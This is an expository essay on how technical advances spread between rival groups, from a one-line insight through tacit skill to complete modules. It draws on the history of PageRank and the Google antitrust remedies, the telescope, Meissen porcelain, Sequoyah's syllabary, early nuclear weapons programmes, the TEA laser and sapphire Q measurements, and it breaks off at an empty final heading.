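# Key insights and engineered modules: what spreads between research groups, how fast, and how far one team can pull ahead

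## What passes from one research group to another

Technical advances usually spread beyond the group that made them. Competitors read a paper, hire someone from the team, buy a licence, take a product apart or work it out independently, and within months or years they have their own version. Economists study this as imitation, and sociologists of science as the transfer of knowledge between laboratories. The economist Robin Hanson and the artificial intelligence (AI) theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over what it means for AI in an online debate that began in late 2008. The practical question in each field is much the same, namely what a group would need from a rival to match its breakthrough and how long that would take.

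How long a leading group stays ahead depends a good deal on what its rivals need to catch up. A competent specialist sometimes needs only to hear a sentence explaining the idea, but in other cases needs a machine that took years to build and that its builders will not sell.

### From a rumour to a working machine

A rival can receive any of five things. The first is news that it works, the bare knowledge that someone has achieved the result. The second is a few-word insight, an idea that a competent specialist can use after hearing it in a sentence or two. The third is a written method, detailed enough to follow. The fourth is tacit knowledge, skill that people cannot fully write down and pass on mainly by working together. The fifth is the module itself, a working part of a larger system, such as code, data or equipment, that took substantial work to build. A web search engine is a good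 example because its best-known idea is very short and nearly everything else about it is very large.

By 1998 Brin and Page, two computer scientists at Stanford, had put a prototype search engine named Google on a public web address. Their paper, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, reported that in November 1997 only one of the four leading commercial engines listed its own page in the top ten results for its own name. A search for "bill clinton" on the prototype returned pages from the White House, while most of the big engines returned none. A competitor who tried the prototype learned that much better ranking was possible, but not how to achieve it.

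Just knowing that something can be done can help another group do it. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, quotes a physicist on helium-neon lasers, which are so slow to align that a builder would never believe in them without knowing that others had succeeded: "Once you know it will go you can do it." Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, makes the same point about the nuclear bomb. Showing that such a bomb is possible raises the chance that somebody else will manage to build one.

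Brin and Page's insight was to rank web pages by the links that point to them, giving more weight to links from pages that themselves rank high. An engineer at another company could hear this in a short conversation and know what to try. Bostrom writes that a general idea of this sort may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". How much the idea helps depends heavily on that preparation.

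The idea was not new either. In *PageRank*, Franceschet (2010) traced the algorithm's circular definition of importance back through sociology and economics to the 1940s. In 1976 Gabriel Pinski and Francis Narin ranked scientific journals on the principle that a journal is influential if other influential journals cite it, and in 1998 Jon Kleinberg published a closely related method for web pages, which he had apparently developed independently. There was no web to rank for most of those 22 years, so nobody had neglected a chance to apply the idea to it. But by the late 1990s a reader of the citation literature already had access to the insight and lacked only a reason to pick it out from all the others. Bostrom treats attention as a separate channel because pointing researchers to one potent idea among many known ones saves them most of the search.

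As a written method the idea takes a few more lines. Brin and Page gave the score of a page A, its PageRank, as

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

where T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and d is a damping factor that they usually set to 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and two outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 4/2 = 1.7 to the score of each page it links to. With forty outgoing links it would add 0.085. Because every score depends on other scores, the programmer starts with equal values and applies the formula to all the pages again and again until the numbers settle. Franceschet puts this at 43 rounds for three digits of accuracy, and Brin and Page could score 26 million pages in a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

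Even this short formula has two faults. Brin and Page wrote that the scores of all pages add up to one, but if every page has at least one outgoing link, the formula as printed makes them add up to the number of pages. Dividing 1 − d by that number corrects this. The formula also doesn't say how to handle pages with no outgoing links, which cause score to be lost. Franceschet describes the usual fix, treating such a page as if it linked to every page. A good programmer would fix both faults quickly.

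Other gaps are harder to see from outside. Besides links, the engine's ranking took account of whether a search word appeared in a page's title, in its address or in the text of links pointing to it, how large the type was, and how close together the search words were. Each factor had a numerical weight, and Brin and Page called finding good values "something of a black art". They asked trusted users to judge results, saved the judgements, and after each change to the ranking checked how it affected the searches already judged. Crawling, the automatic downloading of pages, also depended on experience. Their crawler once got into an online game and filled it with garbage messages, and they thought it virtually impossible to test such a program without running it on a large part of the internet. Someone who has dealt with enough of these accidents builds the next crawler differently, but may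 not be able to list all the reasons.

Collins defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. His definition includes tricks that people keep to themselves, which were common in the search business. Brin and Page quote the chief scientist of Lycos, an early competitor, on how closely the services guarded their details. One talkative employee can reveal a hidden setting to a rival in a minute, but skill takes longer to pass on. The expert does not realise which details the newcomer lacks, and the newcomer does not know what to ask, so they have to watch each other work.

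Brin and Page's prototype of Google consisted of crawlers, a store of compressed pages, a program that indexed them, another that sorted the index by word, and a server that answered queries. They fetched 24 million pages, totalling 147.8 gigabytes, and kept 108.7 gigabytes of compressed text and indexes. Downloading took roughly nine days, with interruptions from full disks and crashes, and sorting took another day on four machines. A university laboratory could manage all of that in the 1990s, but it could not build Google's present system, which runs in data centres around the world. One of that system's databases, which stores facts about people, places and things, holds five billion entries and 500 billion connections between them, according to *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025), a court opinion in the US government's antitrust case against the company.

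### Leak time and rebuilding time

The delay before a rival catches up has two parts. Leak time runs from the discovery until the rival knows of it, and rebuilding time runs from then until the rival has a working equivalent:

time to match = leak time + rebuilding time

The leak time for link ranking ended when Brin and Page published, if not earlier. The rebuilding time depended on what a rival already had. Secrecy about an insight protects a leader mainly against rivals who already have everything else they need. Suppose, with invented figures, that an idea takes six months to leak. An established search company with its own crawler and index needs two more months to add the new ranking, so it catches up after eight months. A newcomer that must first build a crawler and an index needs two more years, so it catches up after thirty months. If the leak time halves to three months, the established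 company catches up after five months, more than a third sooner, and the newcomer after twenty-seven months, a tenth sooner.

The sum is a simplification. A rival may reach the idea independently, as Kleinberg seems to have done, without needing a leak. News that the idea works may prompt people to start building before they know the method. The leader also keeps making progress, so a rival who matches last year's result may still be behind.

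An insight that is quick to explain can still take a long time to use. The idea of improving a search ranking by watching which results people click is as short as the rule about links, and in 1998 Brin and Page already expected some of the most interesting research to come from such usage data. They found the data very difficult to get, because the companies that held it thought it commercially valuable. A new search engine has no clicks to learn from, however well its engineers understand the idea. Mehta, the judge in the antitrust case, found in effect that Google had kept its rivals short of this data for more than a decade. Google's contracts with browser developers, phone makers and wireless carriers steered about half of all American queries to its search engine, along with the record of what people did next.

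How long an index takes to rebuild also depends on how good the copy has to be. Witnesses in the case described an "80-20 problem". A company with enough capital can build, in the short to medium term, an index that answers 80% of queries. The other 20% are rare and specific, and answering them requires obscure sources that are hard to collect. One engine can therefore be slightly worse than another on everyday searches and much worse on unusual ones, and a single figure for rebuilding time would hide this difference.

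Collins recorded a case in physics in which a result became known almost immediately but took other groups about twenty years to reproduce. A group in Moscow had long reported that vibrations die away exceptionally slowly in sapphire crystals, but no Western laboratory measured comparable values until the summer of 1999, after exchange visits. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for at least some of the delay. Doubt also played a part, since Western physicists wondered whether the Russian results were sound and whether the Russian crystals were special.

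### Easy to share, costly to rebuild

In *The Dual Role of Modularity*, Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008) define a module in the usual engineering sense, as a self-contained unit with most of its dependencies inside it and few with the rest of the system. It connects to the rest through an interface, an agreed way of fitting together, and a good interface makes parts easy to swap. After IBM gave its System/360 computers a modular design, other firms sold plug-in devices that competed with IBM's own. But the word "module" can mislead here, because a team can know how a part connects without knowing how to make what is inside it.

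A search engine is a module with a very simple interface. It takes a query and returns a list of results. Another company can offer good search under its own name almost at once if the owner agrees. Otherwise it has to build its own crawler, index and data centres, which is very expensive.

A court can force an owner to share some of what it holds. Judge Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, and in September 2025 he ordered it to license search results to qualified competitors while they develop their own technology. A competitor may use these licences for at most 40% of its queries in the first year, and the share is meant to decline over the five-year term (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*). Google must also share some of its records of what users search for and click, and a one-time snapshot of data about the pages in its index: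 their addresses and identifying numbers, when Google first saw and last crawled them, a spam score and a marker for the type of device. It doesn't have to share the crawled pages themselves. Mehta acknowledged that rivals will still have to build crawlers, crawl the web and process what they find, and he deliberately left out data that came largely from Google's engineering. Yet Google had once shared comparable index data with a partner, Yahoo Japan, under an ordinary agreement.

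Google has resisted orders to share its search data in both the United States and Europe. In January 2026 it asked the American court to postpone the sharing during its appeal, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once competitors had them (PC Gamer, *People use Google because they want to, not because they're forced to*). When the government filed its brief on 21 October, the appeal still had no date for oral argument (U.S. Department of Justice, *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal*, 2026). European regulators have ordered Google to share anonymised search data with rival engines and with AI chatbots that search the web (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). At the end of September Google asked an EU court to suspend that order (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*,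 2026).

An owner can revoke a licence to send queries, but nobody can take back a data set or an insight once a competitor has it.

The gap in effort between sharing a finished system and rebuilding it is even wider for AI. Developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, by running a program over an enormous body of text. The program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next small unit of language. Training the model and running it afterwards both take calculation, known as compute, and developers pay for the chips, data centres and electricity this requires. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and large enough machines can run the model without repeating the training. A group without the file has to pay for the data, compute and engineers again, even if the method has been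 published. A developer can also keep the file and sell the model's answers over the internet, much as Google licenses its search results.

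## Technologies rebuilt from a report, 1609 to 1940

A group that learns only that a technology works has to figure out the rest itself, which has taken anywhere from months to centuries. Galileo built a telescope within months of hearing about one in 1609. Sequoyah, a Cherokee blacksmith, spent about ten years devising a writing system after seeing that English speakers had one. European potters handled Chinese porcelain for two centuries before any of them could make it.

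### The telescope

On 2 October 1608 Hans Lipperhey, a spectacle-maker in Middelburg, applied to the Dutch government for a patent on a device that made distant objects look close, according to the University of Oxford's *The telescope*. It needed only two spectacle lenses the right distance apart. Lipperhey did not get the patent. Jacob Metius applied for one several weeks later, and officials found that many other lens makers also claimed the invention, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. News of the device crossed Europe in a report about a Siamese embassy's visit to The Hague, according to Country Life.

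Galileo Galilei wrote in *Sidereus Nuncius* (1610) that a rumour of the spyglass had reached him about ten months earlier. Some people believed it and others did not, and a letter from an acquaintance in Paris then confirmed it. His account of these reports mentions only what the device did, not how it was built. He put a convex lens in one end of a lead tube and a concave lens in the other, which made objects appear three times closer. His next instrument magnified about eight times, and a later one more than thirty.

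Galileo had few possibilities to try. In *The Assayer* (1623) he recalled reasoning that a flat glass changes nothing, a concave lens shrinks things and a convex lens enlarges but blurs them, so he had to combine a convex lens with a concave one. He overlooked the combination of two convex lenses, which also works. He insisted that the news had only prompted him to think about the problem, though he was answering a critic who had belittled his part in the invention.

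The rumour helped people build a simple telescope, which was easy, and Galileo was not the only person to have one. Thomas Harriot had made a telescope in England by the summer of 1609. A telescope good enough for astronomy was much harder to make, and Galileo's discoveries depended on months of further work on the lenses. He warned readers that they would need a magnification of twenty to see everything he had seen, and he had spared "no labor or expense" to get beyond that.

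### Porcelain

Chinese porcelain reached Europe in quantity after Portuguese ships opened the sea route in the early sixteenth century. A European potter could hold a cup up to the light, tap it, break it and study the edge, so he had far more evidence to work from than Galileo did. But he could learn little about the ingredients this way, because firing at 1,300°C or more makes them unrecognisable. Porcelain combines kaolin, a white clay that keeps its shape at high temperatures, with a mineral that melts and fills the spaces between the clay particles with glass. Because porcelain looks glassy, several workshops tried mixing ground glass into clay. The Medici workshop in Florence made handsome pots this way in the 1570s and 1580s, but they were softer than the Chinese ones.

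The solution came from Saxony, whose ruler, Augustus the Strong, collected porcelain obsessively. He held captive a young alchemist, Johann Friedrich Böttger, who had claimed to make gold. Böttger worked with Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a scholar who had used large burning lenses to study how minerals melt. They tested one local clay after another and produced white porcelain in trials in 1708. Their melting ingredient was alabaster, instead of the feldspar-bearing rock the Chinese used. Augustus opened a factory at Meissen in 1710. A French Jesuit, François Xavier d'Entrecolles, wrote the first detailed European account of the Chinese process in 1712, too late to help Böttger and Tschirnhaus.

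Meissen kept its own secret for about nine years. Claudius du Paquier founded a porcelain factory in Vienna in 1718 and hired away Meissen workers who knew the clays and the kilns. By 1719 he was making porcelain. A few employees had passed on in about a year what nobody had learned from two centuries of handling porcelain cups.

### The Cherokee syllabary

According to Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Sequoyah received paper and other writing materials, the idea of writing, the idea of using separate marks, and the shapes of several dozen marks. He could not speak or read English, so he did not know how the marks worked.

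Sequoyah first kept accounts by drawing each customer beside circles and lines that stood for the debt. Around 1810 he set out to write the Cherokee language. He tried pictures, which were too hard to draw, and then a separate sign for each word, which he abandoned after inventing thousands of signs and still needing more. Eventually he noticed that words are built from a modest number of recurring syllables. He made 200 signs for these and gradually cut them to 85. He took about two dozen from an English spelling book and gave them new sounds, so that D stood for "a" and the numeral 4 for "se". Soon almost all Cherokees could read the script, and they were printing books and newspapers in it.

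The decisive insight, that a sign can stand for a syllable, was therefore Sequoyah's own. The English text he had was even a misleading example, since English letters mostly stand for smaller units of sound. He learned from his neighbours only that it was worth looking for a way to write his own language, but that knowledge was valuable. Diamond estimates that writing took hundreds and possibly thousands of years to develop in Sumer, where nobody had an example to follow.

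### Stimulus diffusion and blueprint copying

In *Stimulus Diffusion* (1940), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber used the title phrase for this kind of borrowing, in which the idea of a thing spreads to another culture without its content, and the recipients must work out the content themselves. Porcelain was one of his examples. He regarded Meissen's porcelain as a real invention, because Europeans found the materials and the process, but not an independent one, because the goal came from China.

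Diamond later placed Kroeber's idea at one end of a spectrum. At the other end is "blueprint copying", in which someone copies or modifies a detailed design. Bishop Ulfilas did this in the fourth century when he assembled a Gothic alphabet from about twenty Greek letters, about five Roman ones and two that he either borrowed from runes or made up. King Sejong's Korean alphabet of 1446 belongs somewhere in the middle. He apparently took its square blocks from Chinese and the principle of one letter per sound from Mongol or Tibetan writing, but he invented the letters. Historians still argue about where the Soviet atomic bomb falls on the spectrum.

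Blueprint copying corresponds roughly to receiving a written method or the module itself. The other end of the scale covers two quite different cases. Sejong had an insight, a few words long, about how alphabets work. Sequoyah knew little more than that writing works, and he spent years on two designs he could have ruled out with that insight.

People who copy from a blueprint still have work to do. The Phoenician alphabet had no proper letters for vowels, so when the Greeks borrowed it, they improved it by reassigning five letters to vowels. Those letters had stood for consonants that Greek lacked.

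### Why one case took months and another centuries

Materials explain much of the difference between the telescope and porcelain. Spectacle-makers had been grinding lenses for about three hundred years when Galileo heard the rumour, so the parts were already on sale. Saxony had kaolin, but nobody had reason to distinguish it from other white clays, and few potters had kilns hot enough to show what it could do. Sequoyah needed only paper, so his difficulty was entirely in the design.

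Skill mattered too. Galileo taught mathematics and knew some optics, and Böttger had the help of a man who had spent years melting minerals. A telescope was also much faster to test than porcelain. Looking through the tube shows at once whether the lenses work, but a potter has to prepare the clay, fire the kiln and wait for it to cool before learning that a recipe has failed.

The amount of information a rival receives is a poor guide to how much they learn about the design. A sentence about a spyglass was more useful than a whole porcelain cup, because it left only a small set of lens combinations to try, while the cup left far more possibilities open. But a sample is sometimes enough. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, notes that Thomas Hancock apparently began work on his process for hardening rubber only after analysing a piece of Charles Goodyear's.

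The durations are not quite comparable. Two centuries passed between the arrival of the cups and the opening of Meissen, but for most of that time no one was running a systematic search. Once a ruler paid for furnaces and specialists, the work took a few years. Sequoyah worked largely alone for his ten years.

### The hints that led nowhere

All three stories end in success, which makes hints look more powerful than they are. Historians know about Sequoyah because the Cherokee adopted his signs. Someone who saw English writing, tried for ten years to invent an equivalent and gave up would probably have left no record. In an invented example, a hundred workshops hear about a new device. Three copy it within a year, two more within ten years, and ninety-five never manage it. If only the successes leave records, a historian finds five cases, most of them very quick, and wrongly concludes that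 a rumour is almost as good as a plan.

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, described the same gap in the history of science. Historians usually know who made a discovery, but not how many others worked on the problem without solving it, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely.

We know of a few hints that came to nothing. Diamond mentions that Aboriginal people in northeastern Australia saw the bows and arrows of the Torres Strait islanders they traded with but did not adopt them. He also describes a clay disk from Crete, made around 1700 BC, with signs pressed into it using at least 45 stamps. The next known printing was in China, about 2,500 years later.

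Successful hints can also disappear from the record. Most scholars assume that the Egyptians invented hieroglyphs independently. Diamond suspects that they got the idea of writing from Sumer, because Egypt traded with Sumer and the script appeared almost fully formed around 3000 BC, with no earlier experiments surviving despite the dry climate. His evidence is circumstantial, but a hint as slight as a traveller's remark would be unlikely to leave direct evidence. The record therefore probably overstates how often a hint is enough, and it may also understate how often apparently independent inventors had one.

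### Are ideas "in the air"?

Undetected hints complicate a well-known argument about simultaneous discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Merton wrote that the history of science records thousands, and in 1961 he proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). He thought the discoveries that only one person makes were the ones that need explaining. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* likewise holds that two or more teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time, because new ideas are often "in the air". If that is right, rivals will soon find a leader's idea without any leak, and secrecy will delay them very little.

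A list of independent discoveries cannot show how common they are. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that also count the work nobody duplicated. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project is about 2.5%. A later study of structural biology, which has nearly complete records of who was working on which protein, found more than one team working on 2.9% of the proteins. Patent disputes over who invented first imply a lower rate, about 0.02% of applications.

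Clancy estimates from these rates that most ideas would not be published by anyone else within twenty years. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54% and 67%.

Important ideas are more likely to have several groups pursuing them. Of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, Potter found some kind of multiple effort behind 105. For 72 of the 190 (38%), at least two efforts succeeded or nearly did. His count is generous in places, since it includes people who only described a workable mechanism and inventors who might have known that others were trying. He also started from a list of inventions famous enough to have well-documented rivals. But these choices can't explain all of the gap between 2% and 38%, and the biology data suggest a reason for it. Proteins that looked likely to attract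 many citations drew far more teams, and the most popular group had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median one.

The number of people searching changes the odds a great deal. If each of n groups independently has a chance p of finding an idea in a given year, then

chance that nobody finds it in t years = (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

If p is 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that none of five groups will have found the idea after twenty years, and a 13% chance with twenty groups. News that the idea works can raise both p and the number of groups, since each group has a better idea of where to look and more people try. The formula assumes that groups fail for unrelated reasons. That was not true of Europe's potters, many of whom made the same wrong guess about glass, so another workshop making that guess added very little to the chance of success.

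Even inventors who arrive at the same idea independently may rely on knowledge that spread earlier. In *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) found that pairs of American inventors who filed identical claims at almost the same time were 1.4 to 4.0 times more likely to live in the same area than comparable pairs, probably because they had drawn on the same local knowledge.

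War shows what happens when scientists stop communicating. Clancy reports that after the First World War began, the share of citations going to scientists on the opposing side fell by 85%, and the subjects of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended. If most ideas had been obvious to anyone with the right training, the two groups should have kept finding the same things. The Cold War had similar effects in mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stumped by a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know about it. He then learned that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on such problems.

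Neither case shows that isolated scientists miss the biggest discoveries, and Clancy found no clear sign that access to Soviet work transformed American mathematics. He concludes that many people could discover the most important ideas, but few could discover the details. If he is right, a rival cut off from the leader would have a good chance of reaching the main idea on its own, but would still lack many of the smaller findings that make it work well.

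## Where written instructions were not enough, 1945 to 2001

Physicists often said after the Second World War that the atomic bomb's main secret was that such a bomb was possible. The United States tested one on 16 July 1945 and revealed that secret three weeks later by bombing Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949 and Britain on 3 October 1952. Both countries knew much more than that a bomb was possible, including details of the American bomb, yet each took longer to build one than the Americans had taken to develop the first.

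The news did matter, especially to governments. During the war British and American physicists were confident that a bomb was feasible, but the German and Soviet governments doubted it too much to spend on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research effort into a top priority, partly because he now knew it could succeed and partly because he felt threatened. Britain's test later helped to persuade the French, many of whom had thought only a superpower could manage such a programme. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by MacKenzie and Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh, gives this history. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

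Rivals also had a good deal in writing. In 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history that described the project in general terms. The Soviet Union got much better information from Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram. The leak time was therefore less than zero, and the Soviet Union spent the whole four years on rebuilding.

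### A bomb on paper

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far newcomers could get without secret information. The laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work. When they wanted to run a test, they described it on paper and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work, and the experts judged their design credible.

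Nobody built Dobson and Selden's design, so the experiment is weak evidence of how long they would have taken to make a working bomb. They also had advantages over the first designers, since they knew that a bomb was possible, had two more decades of published physics, and got answers from experts instead of having to run tests. But the result suggests that keeping the design secret could not hold back a capable rival for long.

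### Copies that took longer than the original

In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Oppenheimer may have been nearly right about the theory, given what Dobson and Selden managed, but he and his colleagues had badly underestimated the engineering.

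Written information was not enough for the Soviet bomb designers either. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, already had a design under way but decided that it would be safer to copy the American one. When he asked for seventy people, officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. According to Khariton, the information from Fuchs did not much reduce the experimental work, and his team had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. The information did help them choose a direction, and together with the Smyth Report it gave them the confidence to try fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

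Britain had people as well as documents, since more than twenty members of a British mission had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. When an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they had to leave their written records behind, so they compiled a manual from memory. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain its principle very clearly, but none of them had worked on every part, and knowing what a finished component should be like was not enough to make one. In 1944 British planners expected all their post-war atomic research to need fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons alone. The team also changed the design along the way, so its bomb was not quite a copy.

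MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled approximate dates for each programme:

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | 10 |

We can't tell from these figures how much of the delay came from missing skill. Every country in the table had to produce its own nuclear material, a huge industrial task even for a team that knows exactly what to do. The later programmes also had less money, and some were less urgent. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell from these dates how long the design work alone would have taken.

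Livermore opened in 1952 and could draw on the American stock of nuclear material and read the Los Alamos documents, but its first two tests, in 1953, were embarrassing failures. The first left the tower that held the device standing. These failures are weaker evidence about copying than they seem, because Livermore had deliberately tried something new instead of copying Los Alamos. The foreign programmes had far less help, yet apparently all succeeded at their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against any strong claim that the skill cannot be transferred.

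Pakistan offers better evidence that written instructions were not enough. American officials said that China had given it the design of a bomb that China had already tested, yet Pakistan still needed several years to master an important part of it. One official said that having a design did not guarantee a working bomb on the first try.

### Knowing more than one can tell

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that these teams lacked tacit knowledge and had to create it again for themselves. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, quotes his summary: "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi also had a political purpose. He feared that governments would try to plan science, and argued that officials could not run research well because they could never have the personal skill it depends on.

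Riding a bicycle is the usual example of a skill that written instructions can't fully teach. Most people who can ride couldn't say how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Mackenzie and Spinardi used this example in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima.

They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave, but they said they still needed judgement to know when to trust the predictions. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and given up. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. They learned mostly by working beside older designers. By one estimate, the United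 States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said that testing maintained their judgement, so they had a reason to stress its importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgement was needed, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on sophisticated weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to a simple one.

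If bomb-making depends on skill that people pass on in person, it can be lost, because skill, unlike a written record, decays without practice and dies with the last people who have it. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that if all design and production stopped for about two generations, a country that wanted the bomb again would have to go through something like the original invention. In this limited sense, nuclear weapons could be "uninvented". Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, also counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

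The argument about loss was a qualified prediction. Later designers would know that the task was possible and roughly how hard it was. They could borrow skills from civilian nuclear power and other military work, and they might settle for something cruder. People sometimes recover lost skills. Modern archaeologists have taught themselves to make stone tools, though they can't be certain that their methods are the ones Stone Age people used.

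### The laser that nobody built from a paper

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, which produces a powerful beam from carbon dioxide at atmospheric pressure. The laser is inexpensive and fits on a laboratory bench, so it is a better test of what written instructions can do than a weapon that needs its own industry. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Most British scientists heard about it from a short note in *New Scientist* in January 1970, and the first journal article followed in June.

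Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found that seven British laboratories, two government and five university, had built the TEA laser or were building it in the summer of 1971. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. He interviewed staff at all seven, and then at the North American laboratories where the technique originated.

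Nobody Collins spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned through visits, telephone calls and exchanges of staff. Collins mapped twelve links along which useful knowledge had passed between laboratories, four of which involved someone moving to another laboratory for a long stay. Du Paquier had similarly brought porcelain-making to Vienna by hiring, and AI companies still recruit from one another partly to gain this kind of knowledge.

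Contact helped only if the other person had built a working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never made one work. Even a laboratory with a working laser did not always know why it worked. One such laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes, the metal parts that the current passes between, and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One British group found electrodes that precise impossible to make. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well.

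Other details mattered a great deal, although the instructions didn't single them out. Collins gave an example years later in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor is a heavy electrical component, so a builder naturally puts it on the bench. The wire is then too long, and the laser fails. A builder who had visited a working laboratory would have seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode.

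Scientists withheld some of the knowledge deliberately. They admitted to Collins that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one of the inventors' colleagues said that a published article should prove the result without letting anyone else repeat it. The university groups saw each other as competitors and barely cooperated, and as a result the group with the electrode problem lost perhaps six months and £2,000. A more open community might have managed better with the same papers. Collins noted that a much fuller article had since appeared, with scale drawings and part numbers, and that an American group trying to build from it had started by telephoning the authors.

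Seven laboratories are a small sample, and Collins chose a new experimental technique partly because it suited his argument. He did not claim that building the laser from publications was impossible. A British laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so a group with enough experience could get close without copying.

### The sapphire measurements

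Collins's later study of sapphire concerns a measurement that Western physicists had trouble believing as well as repeating. They wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, which must vibrate very purely so that their own noise does not hide the signal. The measure of this is the quality factor, Q. If a crystal vibrates f times a second and its vibrations take τ seconds to shrink to about 37% of their starting size, then

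$$Q = \pi f \tau$$

The Moscow group reported a Q of up to 400 million, while Western groups had reached only about 50 million. The crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, and at that frequency the higher Q gives a decay time of 53 minutes and the lower one less than 7.

The experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibrations fade. Any energy that escapes into the thread or the clamp makes the crystal's Q look lower than it is. In the summer of 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and found that this crystal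 was not as good as he had said. He returned with another in June 1999, and after a week of long days they measured a Q above 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the result in California with no Russian present.

The visitors to Moscow learned mostly about small choices. Checkhov used fine silk where they had used piano wire, and he hung the crystal on a very short thread. He saved time by not pumping out all the air until the final measurement. He also greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied this and found it worked only for people with the right skin, so they recorded in their notebook which colleague had greased which thread.

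Some of this was already in print. A book by the Moscow group recommended a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, and included a drawing with a short thread. But the book didn't specify the amount of fat, and a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch. Above all, the Glasgow group learned to be patient. They had been accepting a reading after a morning of similar results, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

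The twenty years between the Russian and Western results overstate the delay that tacit knowledge caused. Collins writes of only "some years of effort" in the West, and the Russians had let others suspect that their crystals were special. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported matching the result independently, so the visits were not the only way to achieve it.

### What a visit passes on

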